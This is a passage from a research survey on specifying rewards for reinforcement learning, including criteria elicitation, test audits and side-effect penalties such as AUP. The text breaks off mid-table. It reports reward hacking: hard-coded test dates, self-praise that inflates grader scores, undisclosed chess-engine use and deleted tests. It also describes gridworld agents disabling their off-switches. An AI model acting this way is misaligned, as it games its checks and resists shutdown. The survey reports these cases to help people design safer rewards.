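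Senczyszyn and colleagues applied their version to a simulated delivery drone flying through a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 meters from obstacles and deliver its package within 0.5 meters of the target. They listed three hazards and four losses, which ranged from injury to a failed mission. After training a policy for 20 million time steps, they tested parts of the mission separately. Their framework varies sensor noise, control delays and wind to find failures, which designers then use to revise the reward. If wind makes landings unsafe, for example, they might penalize high touchdown speeds and train with more wind.

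Analysts identify the unsafe actions and their causes by testing a policy that has already completed a training run, so before the run they have only the list of losses and hazards. The cycle of testing and revision stops when the policy meets all the safety criteria, but those criteria can't cover a loss that the analysts failed to list.

### Few tests in reinforcement learning

There is little evidence on how well these methods work for reinforcement learning. *Teaching Requirements Engineering for AI* (2024) notes a lack of validated requirements techniques for AI systems in general.

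*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to reinforcement learning algorithms for injecting insulin. Three analysts, two of them experts in reinforcement learning, met every two weeks from February to August 2023 and worked on two analyses. The technology was still at the research stage, and the analysts didn't consider how a clinic would operate it. The study is evidence that experts can do such an analysis, but that it takes a lot of their time.

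*SAT-MARL* (2020) tested a later step, turning known requirements into reward terms. Agents trained on simple task rewards often reached the goal but tended to violate the system's other requirements. When reward terms for those requirements were added, agents could take them into account and still reach the goal. The researchers also suggest that a requirement that needs no reward term may not belong in the specification. Dropping the requirement seems risky before a larger run, in which a more skilled policy might gain by violating it.

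Bennaceur and colleagues used obstacle analysis on an automated braking system that combines a learned pedestrian detector with fixed rules for braking. They generated simulated scenes that varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake in some scenes with children, pedestrians crossing from left to right, or poor weather. Before treating a failure as an obstacle, they checked whether the scene fell within the conditions the system was meant to handle. They could then change the system, clarify the requirement or state the limits of use more precisely. They don't claim that this finds every failure, because the search covers only the features someone has put into the scene generator. The study also doesn't involve a reinforcement learning reward.

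*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) uses KAOS to design safeguards for AI agents. When an agent repeatedly meets unexpected conditions, engineers add those conditions to the goal model as obstacles.

None of these studies tests whether analysts could have predicted what reinforcement learning would change in a language model. To test this directly, researchers could give analysts the specification and environment before a run, ask them to list the changes they expect, and compare that list with the changes found afterwards.

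### Criteria that emerge during grading

The main objection to listing requirements in advance is that people often discover what they want by judging examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They asked nine practitioners who had built products with language models to think aloud while writing automatic checks for a model's outputs. The model had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects good-or-bad grades and picks the checks that best match them.

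Eight of the nine were pleased with how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, but grading still changed their minds. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new types of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had required every entity to be a proper noun, but decided after seeing more outputs that most was enough. Another participant became unsure whether the model should extract a brand name that appeared only in a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

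The two participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria found this useful, and one said it had revealed rules missing from the prompt. Another participant, who had chosen criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. This suggests that designers can improve requirements elicitation with little effort by showing stakeholders rollouts before training and asking what is wrong with each. The rollouts can come from the starting policy and, if available, from stronger models.

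Such a pilot will reveal criteria that people hold but haven't put into words, but it can't settle criteria that depend on behavior the policy hasn't yet learned. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, because those criteria were adapting to the particular outputs. They compare this to the way courts keep facing new questions as new cases arrive. If they are right, a reward that matches everyone's wishes at the start of a run may stop matching them as the policy changes.

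The study was small, and every participant worked on the same basic task, although three changed the prompt. Participants also had little time to revise their checks, so the study can't show whether drift slows after days or weeks. It does show that a list can change within an hour even if it looked complete to the person who approved it.

### Eliciting criteria during training

One response is to keep looking for criteria as the policy changes. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, do this with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for judging an answer. For each answer, a model marks every criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is

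R = Σ wₖfₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, fₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the lower sum includes only positive weights.

Their example of a gap is a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide. It gives full marks to any answer that says limewater turns milky, even if the answer also includes irrelevant chemistry. Policies can also learn to exploit a rubric. Earlier research found a policy that praised its own answers, which often led the grading model to score them too highly.

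At each training step, Rezaei and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. For each question, sample eight answers from the current policy and eight from a comparison policy, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. Show a separate model each pair of answers, along with the existing rubric. This model looks for differences that the rubric misses and turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights.
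3. Merge duplicates and add the remaining criteria to the rubric for that question.
4. Score the current policy's answers and update the policy.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the new criteria. Adding the criteria to human-written rubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 46.4% to 54.0% or 55.0%, depending on the comparison policy. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 36.2% to 37.6% or 38.1%, while grade-school mathematics barely changed. Criteria written from single answers instead of pairs gave 48.1% on AlpacaEval, though they did about as well as those from pairs on the researchers' own general-purpose rubrics. These gains suggest that the new criteria were useful, but don't measure how many important omissions remained.

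Rezaei and colleagues also derive a bound on the error that unlisted criteria cause in each update:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_I‖₁

Here g_U is the update direction under the true reward, g_R is the direction under the current rubric, and the square root measures how sensitive the policy π is to changes in its parameters. The last factor, ‖w_I‖₁, is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. But nobody can calculate the total weight without knowing what is missing, so a designer can't use it to decide when to stop adding criteria. The researchers describe the method as a step toward the full set of criteria rather than a complete recovery of it.

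The comparison also can't discover a quality that neither answer has, because the instructions require each new criterion to come from one of the two answers. If neither policy ever mentions deleted tests in its reports, comparing those reports won't reveal the omission. A model also selects which differences matter, and its choices may not match those of the people who will use the policy. Because new criteria arrive after training has begun, the method reacts to many changes instead of predicting them. Designers could reduce the delay by running the comparison on a short trial first.

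### Four attempts and a statement of what correct means

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two large models, describes an audit that compares each coding task's tests with its specification. Before training, a coding agent attempts every task four times. A second agent, the auditor, then receives the problem statement, the tests, a reference solution and all four attempts, including their logs. The audit has three steps:

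1. State what a correct solution requires and check whether the tests capture it.
2. Judge each attempt against those requirements.
3. Compare each judgment with the reward that the attempt received.

A task goes to further review if an incorrect solution passes, which suggests that the tests are incomplete, or if a correct solution fails, which suggests that the tests are too strict or didn't run properly.

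In the date-parsing example, the auditor might state that the fix must work for every format named in the bug report. An attempt that hard-codes the three dates in the tests would pass them without meeting that requirement. Without the auditor's statement, four passing attempts would all look successful.

The auditor can see the attempts and the reference solution when it writes its statement, so they may influence what it counts as correct. In a stricter version, the auditor would write the statement from the problem description alone. In its account of the audit, Xiaomi doesn't report how many tasks were flagged or how often those flags were right. Because the audit measures attempts against the task specification, it won't count an untidy patch or a misleading report as a fault unless the specification covers them.

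For some coding tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi also created rubrics that go beyond correctness. An agent compared several attempts with the task and the project's code, then wrote criteria for the solution and for how the policy worked. During training, the reward was

R = R_test × S_sol × S_beh

where R_test is 1 or 0, S_sol scores the solution and S_beh scores the behavior, such as whether the policy checked the effects of its changes. A failing attempt still earns nothing, but passing attempts can now receive different rewards. If a careful patch scores 0.9 on both rubrics and a careless one scores 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 0.81 and 0.24, whereas the tests alone would give 1 to both.

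The agent can include a criterion that the task supports even if no attempt meets it, which pairwise comparison would miss. But the agent still has to recognize that the criterion matters. For office-style tasks, Xiaomi collected attempts from models of different abilities so that reviewers could see more kinds of failure. It also added checks for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases. Another agent searched the environments for exploits before training.

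### Stress-testing the specification

A specification can also be unclear or contradict itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for these faults in model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave and that developers use to shape training rewards. They sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. One request asked for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing would definitely halve its costs, with no caveats. Filtering left more than 300,000 distinct requests.

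Twelve models answered each request. Another model rated how strongly each answer favored each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of these ratings across the twelve models, for whichever value had the larger one. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models pointed to faults in the specification. They had three models judge answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. By the judges' majority vote, all five models broke the specification in 9.7% of scenarios where the five disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed little. If five very different answers all fail, the specification may leave no acceptable answer, and the researchers found contradictory principles among these cases. In other scenarios, very different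 answers all passed, which suggests that the specification gave too little guidance.

The judges are a weak point, since any two agreed only about 70% of the time. Counting an answer as a failure when any one judge objected, instead of a majority, raised the 9.7% figure to 49.4%. Some disagreements came from reading the same principle differently, so they help to locate unclear wording. The percentages are much less reliable as a measure of how many faults the specification has.

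A designer could apply this approach to a reward before training. For the coding agent, "stay within the parser" conflicts with "fix the cause of the bug" when the cause is in a shared helper function. If several models handle that conflict differently, the task description probably needs to specify which instruction takes priority. However, the approach only finds conflicts between values on the list, and models that share a tendency may all give the same wrong answer.

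A small experiment shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program and scores only by winning. The prompt said the test measured the model's "ability", and Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games without disclosing it. When Hoang replaced "ability" with "own reasoning", Astra used the engine in 1 of 10 games and lost the other 9. Hoang argues that researchers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking a stated one.

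Hoang chose this wording after seeing the unwanted behavior and testing 41 versions of the prompt. In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that people using a model in practice need to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. The result therefore supports writing clear specifications but doesn't show that a designer could have found the right wording in advance. An ambiguous rule about tools also doesn't explain why the model didn't disclose its engine use, which is a separate problem.

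### Treating the written reward as evidence

Some gaps will remain however carefully designers revise a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. The paper assumes that designers choose a reward because it produces good behavior in the environments they had in mind, so it may give little evidence of what they want in other environments.

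Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the true weights and M̃ the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals when an agent follows w̃ in M̃. The chance that a designer would write w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some other set of weights, w, is the true one:

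P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of those weights before seeing the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written. Without Z(w), the calculation would favor weights that give high scores to all behavior. Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because it requires predicting how an agent would behave under each possible reward. The researchers therefore use approximations.

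The main example is a robot that must reach a target while avoiding grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass and doesn't think of lava, so the written reward gives lava a weight of zero. Lava appears only after deployment. Because the training maps contain no lava, the lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight in w therefore drops out of both exp(β wᵀφ̃) and Z(w), and the written reward provides no evidence about it.

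The robot must then act on that uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.1. A shortcut through one square of lava takes 5 steps and a detour takes 9, so before counting the lava they are worth 0.5 and 0.1. If the lava's weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1, its average effect is zero, and a robot that maximizes average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot consider several plausible rewards and choose the route with the best worst case. The shortcut could be worth as little as −0.5, while the detour is worth 0.1 either way, so the robot takes the detour.

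The same reasoning can reduce reward hacking. In another version, two sensors give matching readings of the terrain during training but differ on lava, which one of them reads as the target. The written reward uses one sensor, but a reward using the other would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors identify. In coding, "the tests pass" and "the bug is gone" may match on every training task the designer has examined but differ later.

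The researchers also tried a harder version without a feature for lava. The robot received 50 raw measurements of each square, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The robot still largely avoided lava, because lava produced unusual measurements and some plausible rewards penalized them. The method worked much less well when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so its labels discarded much of the information showing that the terrain was new.

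Designers don't need to name the missing dimension, but the features must carry information about it, and the set of possible rewards must include a good approximation to the true one. The researchers note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of them probably couldn't represent the true reward. Similarly, if a coding agent's features are tests passed, files changed and lines changed, no choice of weights can penalize a misleading report. Using the full text of each rollout would include the report, but designers would then need a sensible prior over an enormous range of possible rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes a prior over true rewards and a practical way to update it.

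A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that may be good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about cases it is unsure of.

### Choosing what the designer sees next

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same uncertainty to choose which environment the designer should examine next. Their method repeats four steps:

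1. The designer writes a reward that works in the environments examined so far.
2. The algorithm uses inverse reward design to estimate which true rewards are plausible.
3. It samples candidate environments and selects the one where the designer's next answer should reduce the uncertainty most.
4. The designer looks at the resulting behavior in that environment and revises the reward.

For a candidate environment M, the expected reduction in uncertainty is

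f(M) = H[w | designs so far] − E(H[w | designs so far and a design for M])

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the plausible rewards are, and E averages over the answers the designer might give. An environment scores highly if different plausible rewards would lead to different behavior there. The designer can also write a separate reward for each environment, an approach from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines these rewards as independent evidence about the true one.

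He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The reward combined speed, control effort, lane position, and distance from other cars, obstacles and the edge of the road. With simulated designers, their method recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded roads. In one case, it selected a road with only two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

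They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. They measured the results by counting violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and driving off the road. Their method led to the fewest violations on average. Some of the failures that the experts rated most serious broke none of the seven criteria, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. When the method showed the experts bad driving that the written criteria had missed, they could recognize it, which is how criteria drift can be useful.

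The method also lets the designer add a feature, and the algorithm then recalculates what all the earlier rewards imply with that feature included. But the designer has to notice that something is missing and define it. The algorithm selects environments based on uncertainty about the weights of existing features, so it will expose a missing feature only if it happens to select an environment where the omission is visible. The method also needs a set of development environments that resembles the situations the agent will meet later.

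The main obstacle to using this method for language models is the amount of computation it requires. For every proposal, the algorithm must find the best behavior for each plausible reward in each candidate environment. With 100 rewards and 100 environments, there are 10,000 planning problems. He and Dragan could solve them in batches in their simple driving simulator, but for a language model, finding the best behavior under even one reward takes a training run. They leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

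To save compute, designers could skip the training and instead collect rollouts from existing models, score them under several plausible rewards, and examine the tasks where those rewards disagree most about which rollout is best. This would make better use of the designers' time than reading rollouts at random, but it would test the rewards only on behavior that existing models produce.

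## Penalties for side effects that nobody listed

A side-effect penalty reduces reward whenever the policy makes an unnecessary change to its surroundings. Unlike interviews, checklists and rubrics, it doesn't depend on somebody recognizing what is missing. If breaking things counts as a large change, the penalty discourages a robot from breaking a vase in its path even if the designer forgot about the vase.

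*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) relates the problem of unlisted side effects to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. A list of everything an agent should leave alone would be just as long. Banning all irreversible change doesn't work either, because an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A penalty is more flexible because it can let the agent break eggs when the reward for the omelette is large enough, while still deterring it from breaking a vase to save a few seconds.

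### Baseline, deviation and weight

With a side-effect penalty, the agent receives at each step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The baseline, s′, is the state to which the designer compares the new state. The deviation measure, d, gives the size of the difference, and the weight, β, sets how much it matters.

There are three common baselines:

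- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

A side-effect penalty measured against the starting state can make an agent block other people's changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty, which the researchers call interference. The same baseline would penalize a coding agent for a colleague's new commit.

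An inaction baseline removes this problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can cause offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own good work. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. The agent therefore removes the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

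The stepwise baseline penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. But it misses delayed harm. A vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch this harm, the designer simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing more, starting from the current state and from the baseline, and compares the two futures.

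### Measuring how much changed

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested it with a box that blocks the agent's way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it aside and can still move it later. The agent can't restore the starting position in either case, so both routes received the same penalty, and the agent chose the short one under all three baselines.

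Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many situations have become harder to reach:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′ₜ; y) − R(sₜ; y), 0)

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, and the maximum is over all policies it could follow. The discount γ makes distant states count for less. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching y. The sum runs over every state y in the set of states S, so d is the average loss of access.

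Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with auxiliary rewards, which represent other goals the agent might have. Their method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i if it takes action a now, and ∅ means doing nothing. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. These rewards can be random, because an action like breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its owners really have.

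### One penalty by hand

For example, an agent in a room of six squares starts at A and must reach C. It breaks a vase if it enters B. The episode continues after the agent reaches C.

| A (start) | B (vase) | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The shortcut through B takes 2 steps, and the detour through D, E and F takes 4. A state consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. The vase is intact in 5 states, because the agent can't stand in B without breaking it, and broken in 6.

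For relative reachability with γ = 1, the agent can reach all 11 states while the vase is intact and only 6 after it breaks. Entering B therefore has a deviation of 5/11, or about 0.45, and the detour has none. If each step costs 1 point, the shortcut saves 2 points. With a stepwise baseline, the agent takes the detour when β is above 4.4.

For AUP, suppose one auxiliary goal pays 1 point per step while the vase is intact and another pays 1 point per step while it is broken, with a discount of 0.9. Counting the current step, the attainable totals at A are:

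| Action at A | Intact-vase goal | Broken-vase goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 |
| Enter B | 1 | 9 |
| Enter D | 10 | 7.29 |

Entering B changes the totals by 9 and 0.9, so the penalty is 9.9λ/18.1, or 0.55λ. The penalty for entering D is 0.81λ/18.1, or 0.04λ, and the penalty for the whole detour is about 0.18λ. AUP penalizes the detour because each step moves the agent closer to or farther from the vase, which changes how soon the agent could break it.

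### Why AUP also penalizes increases

AUP penalizes the agent for becoming better able to achieve a goal as well as for becoming less able, because a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it from preventing its own shutdown. If people are about to switch it off, disabling the off switch makes the agent better able to achieve almost any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP with 30 random auxiliary rewards in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid a different behavior in each: pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

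| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Box, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP, decreases only | Off-switch |
| AUP without simulated futures | Off-switch |
| Full AUP, stepwise baseline | None |

The version without simulated futures failed because it compared disabling the switch with waiting a single step. The agent could still disable the switch after waiting, so the difference looked small. Full AUP avoided this by using a perfect model of the environment to look several steps ahead. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing increases can also discourage improvements people would want.

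The penalty weight λ can also be set too high. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, and the agent could then no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore brought a reward of 1 and a penalty of exactly λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight β separately for each penalty and environment, using a hidden score that included the side effect. This is a fair way to measure a penalty's best performance. But a designer who hasn't thought of the vase has no such score, so the results don't show that designers could have found the right weight.

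### Future tasks

The stepwise baseline has its own fault, which is that it can leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for this predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. A stepwise baseline also works badly where doing nothing is dangerous. If a driverless car stops steering on a winding road, it will crash. The penalty compares the car's actions with that crash, so it wouldn't discourage the car from spilling coffee on the seats.

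Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. They therefore reward the agent for remaining able to complete a future task, which they draw at random from all the states it could be asked to reach. In a deterministic environment, the extra reward is

β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)

F(i) is the probability of task i. The agent would need nᵢ steps to complete it from the current state and n′ᵢ steps from the inaction baseline. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. If nobody could complete a task after inaction, n′ᵢ is infinite and the term is zero whatever the agent does. The agent therefore earns nothing for saving the sushi, because the person would have eaten it by default.

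They tested this in four kinds of gridworld, including versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can leave boxes stuck against walls. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Sokoban, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
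| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network estimate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle that case but still left about one box stuck per episode. The researchers set the penalty's weight, β, to the highest value that still let the agent complete its task or, in the neural network version, earn at least 90% of the reward. A designer can follow this rule without knowing what the side effects are.

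Because the method compares the current state with the one that inaction since the start would have produced, it can again encourage offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own actions. Krakovna and colleagues argue that some offsetting is desirable, such as closing a door the agent opened. To prevent harmful offsetting, such as breaking a vase after rescuing it, they suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe rather than for the rescue. The designer must then specify what the task should achieve, which is easier than listing everything the agent shouldn't damage.

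Random events are harder to handle. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and protect the vase in the rest, so the baseline must replay the same random events. A simulator can do this, but the researchers don't know how to do it without one.

### SafeLife

The gridworlds have dozens of states and usually one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbors it has, so a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells, but damaging the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't change the reward.

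To measure side effects, the researchers run two copies of the level, one without the agent and one that continues after the agent has finished. They average the positions of the green cells over 1,000 steps in each copy, then calculate how far cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. They insist that a training penalty must not single out green cells, because that would test the agent on a harm that somebody had listed.

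Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. On the standard schedule, training had three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train a network that compresses each view of the grid into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although it had no chosen meaning.
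2. For 1 million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
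| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near sources of random new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The agents protected patterns that were not specified in either the reward or the penalty, sometimes while earning more reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also happened to guide learning toward the task.

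They also tried penalizing every cell that differed from its initial state. In two of the three tasks without random new cells, this penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP, because the agent causes nearly every change to a green cell in a static level. But the agent earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. This is the starting-state problem again, since the agent was penalized for changes it hadn't made.

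The main results come from testing agents on the same levels they trained on, in sets of eight, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, the opposite of the gridworld result, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A designer working with a new environment would therefore have little basis for choosing these settings in advance.

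### A penalty derived from delayed instructions

In the methods above, researchers chose the form of the penalty because it seemed sensible. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives a similar penalty from uncertainty about the objective. In its model, the agent starts with only a probability distribution over possible rewards, and a person reveals the true reward at some later step. Until then, the agent does best by balancing the reward it expects to collect now against its ability to do well later under whichever reward turns out to be true.

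If the person has the same probability p of revealing the true reward at every step, the agent should maximize

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · E[V_R(s^∅) − V_R(s)]

with a discount of (1 − p)γ. R̄ is the average of the possible rewards. V_R(s) is the most the agent could collect from state s if R turns out to be the true reward, and s^∅ is the state after doing nothing since the start. The weight on lost opportunities is the odds that the agent learns the true reward at any given step. If p is 0.01, the weight is about 0.01, and if p is 0.5, it is 1. Turner and colleagues write that the weight grows without limit as p approaches zero, but p/(1 − p) approaches zero as well. That makes sense, because an agent that expects a long wait has less to gain from keeping its options open.

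The formula accounts for the weight but not for the other parts of AUP. The agent can't affect s^∅, so the choice of baseline doesn't change which policy is best. The formula also rewards gains in ability, whereas AUP penalizes them. In this model, the person reveals the objective whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to avoid correction, though real agents might have one. The researchers concede that choosing a baseline, and deciding whether to count increases, "remains more of an art than a science".

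In one experiment, an agent using attainable utility preservation (AUP) acted in the box and pacing-person gridworlds and was given its objective at step 10. Over 1,000 random objectives, it scored higher than an agent without a penalty on 780 in the box world, but on only 493 in the pacing-person world, where the median difference was about zero. AUP had a large advantage when the true objective penalized the known side effect, and it lost little when the objective was the exact opposite. Preserving options is thus a reasonable default when the real objective is unknown, but it doesn't help with every objective.

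### Agents that edit files and databases

The baseline is easier to compute for language-model agents because they often train in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of files and software. A designer can compare the agent's sandbox with an untouched copy. In Xiaomi's office-style tasks, for example, imitations of real software run locally, and every attempt starts from the same saved state. The grading rubrics include checks for unintended changes to unrelated files or databases. Each rubric item is pass or fail, and code can verify exact properties such as the values in a database.

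This kind of check can catch harm that nobody predicted. If a task allows changes to one invoice, code can compare all the other records before and after the agent runs. The designer has to list what the agent may change, which is usually shorter than a list of what it may not. But that limit can be too strict, as "edit only the parser" was. In its description of the checks, Xiaomi doesn't explain how it decides which files are unrelated or give figures on how often agents failed.

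Measuring the size of a change is more difficult. Counting changed lines repeats the simple SafeLife penalty, and in coding it would mostly discourage useful tests. A penalty based on reachability would barely penalize reformatting an entire file, because version control can restore any saved file with one command. It would heavily penalize deleting unsaved work or emailing a customer, because the agent can't undo either. This suits a designer who worries about disasters, but it misses the untidy edits that make maintainers reject patches.

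Ordinary software testing has a close counterpart to future tasks. Xiaomi's coding tasks include "pass-to-pass" tests, which pass before the reference fix and must still pass after it. Each one checks something people could do before the agent changed the code and should still be able to do. Tests that already failed don't count against the agent, just as the sushi doesn't in the earlier example. But pass-to-pass tests are cruder than the future-task method because they cover only what already works. In the date-parsing example, the agent could delete the two failing tests without penalty, even though that would make a later repair harder.

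AUP would have to estimate how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal after each possible action, which is impractical when an action can be any command. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces these estimates with scores from evaluators of any kind, such as smaller models. The designer must then choose what the evaluators look for, which means writing part of the list of side effects that AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

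Çağatan and Zhao's text games provide some evidence on how language models behave without a penalty for side effects. One game, a Sokoban puzzle, tests for irreversible side effects. The models saw only the grid and the available moves. Side effects were included in the hidden reward but not in the observed one.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 |
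| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 |

The maximum for both rewards is about 45. All four models, which date from 2025, lost between 6 and 10 points to side effects, a smaller gap than in some of the other games. They had no instructions to be careful with the box. The researchers didn't use this game in their reinforcement learning runs or test a penalty on it, so the figures describe the models' existing behavior, not the effect of training.

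### Changes that the measure misses

A general penalty saves designers from listing harms, but they still have to choose what counts as a change. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent swaps the sushi on the belt for a vase. The agent's empowerment, a measure of how much control it has over its future, could stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would ignore the missing sushi. The classifier with no category for lava caused the same problem in the inverse reward design experiments.

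The date-parsing task shows how much depends on the measure. Suppose the agent takes each of these actions while fixing the bug:

| Action | Lines changed | Difficulty of undoing | Tests that used to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
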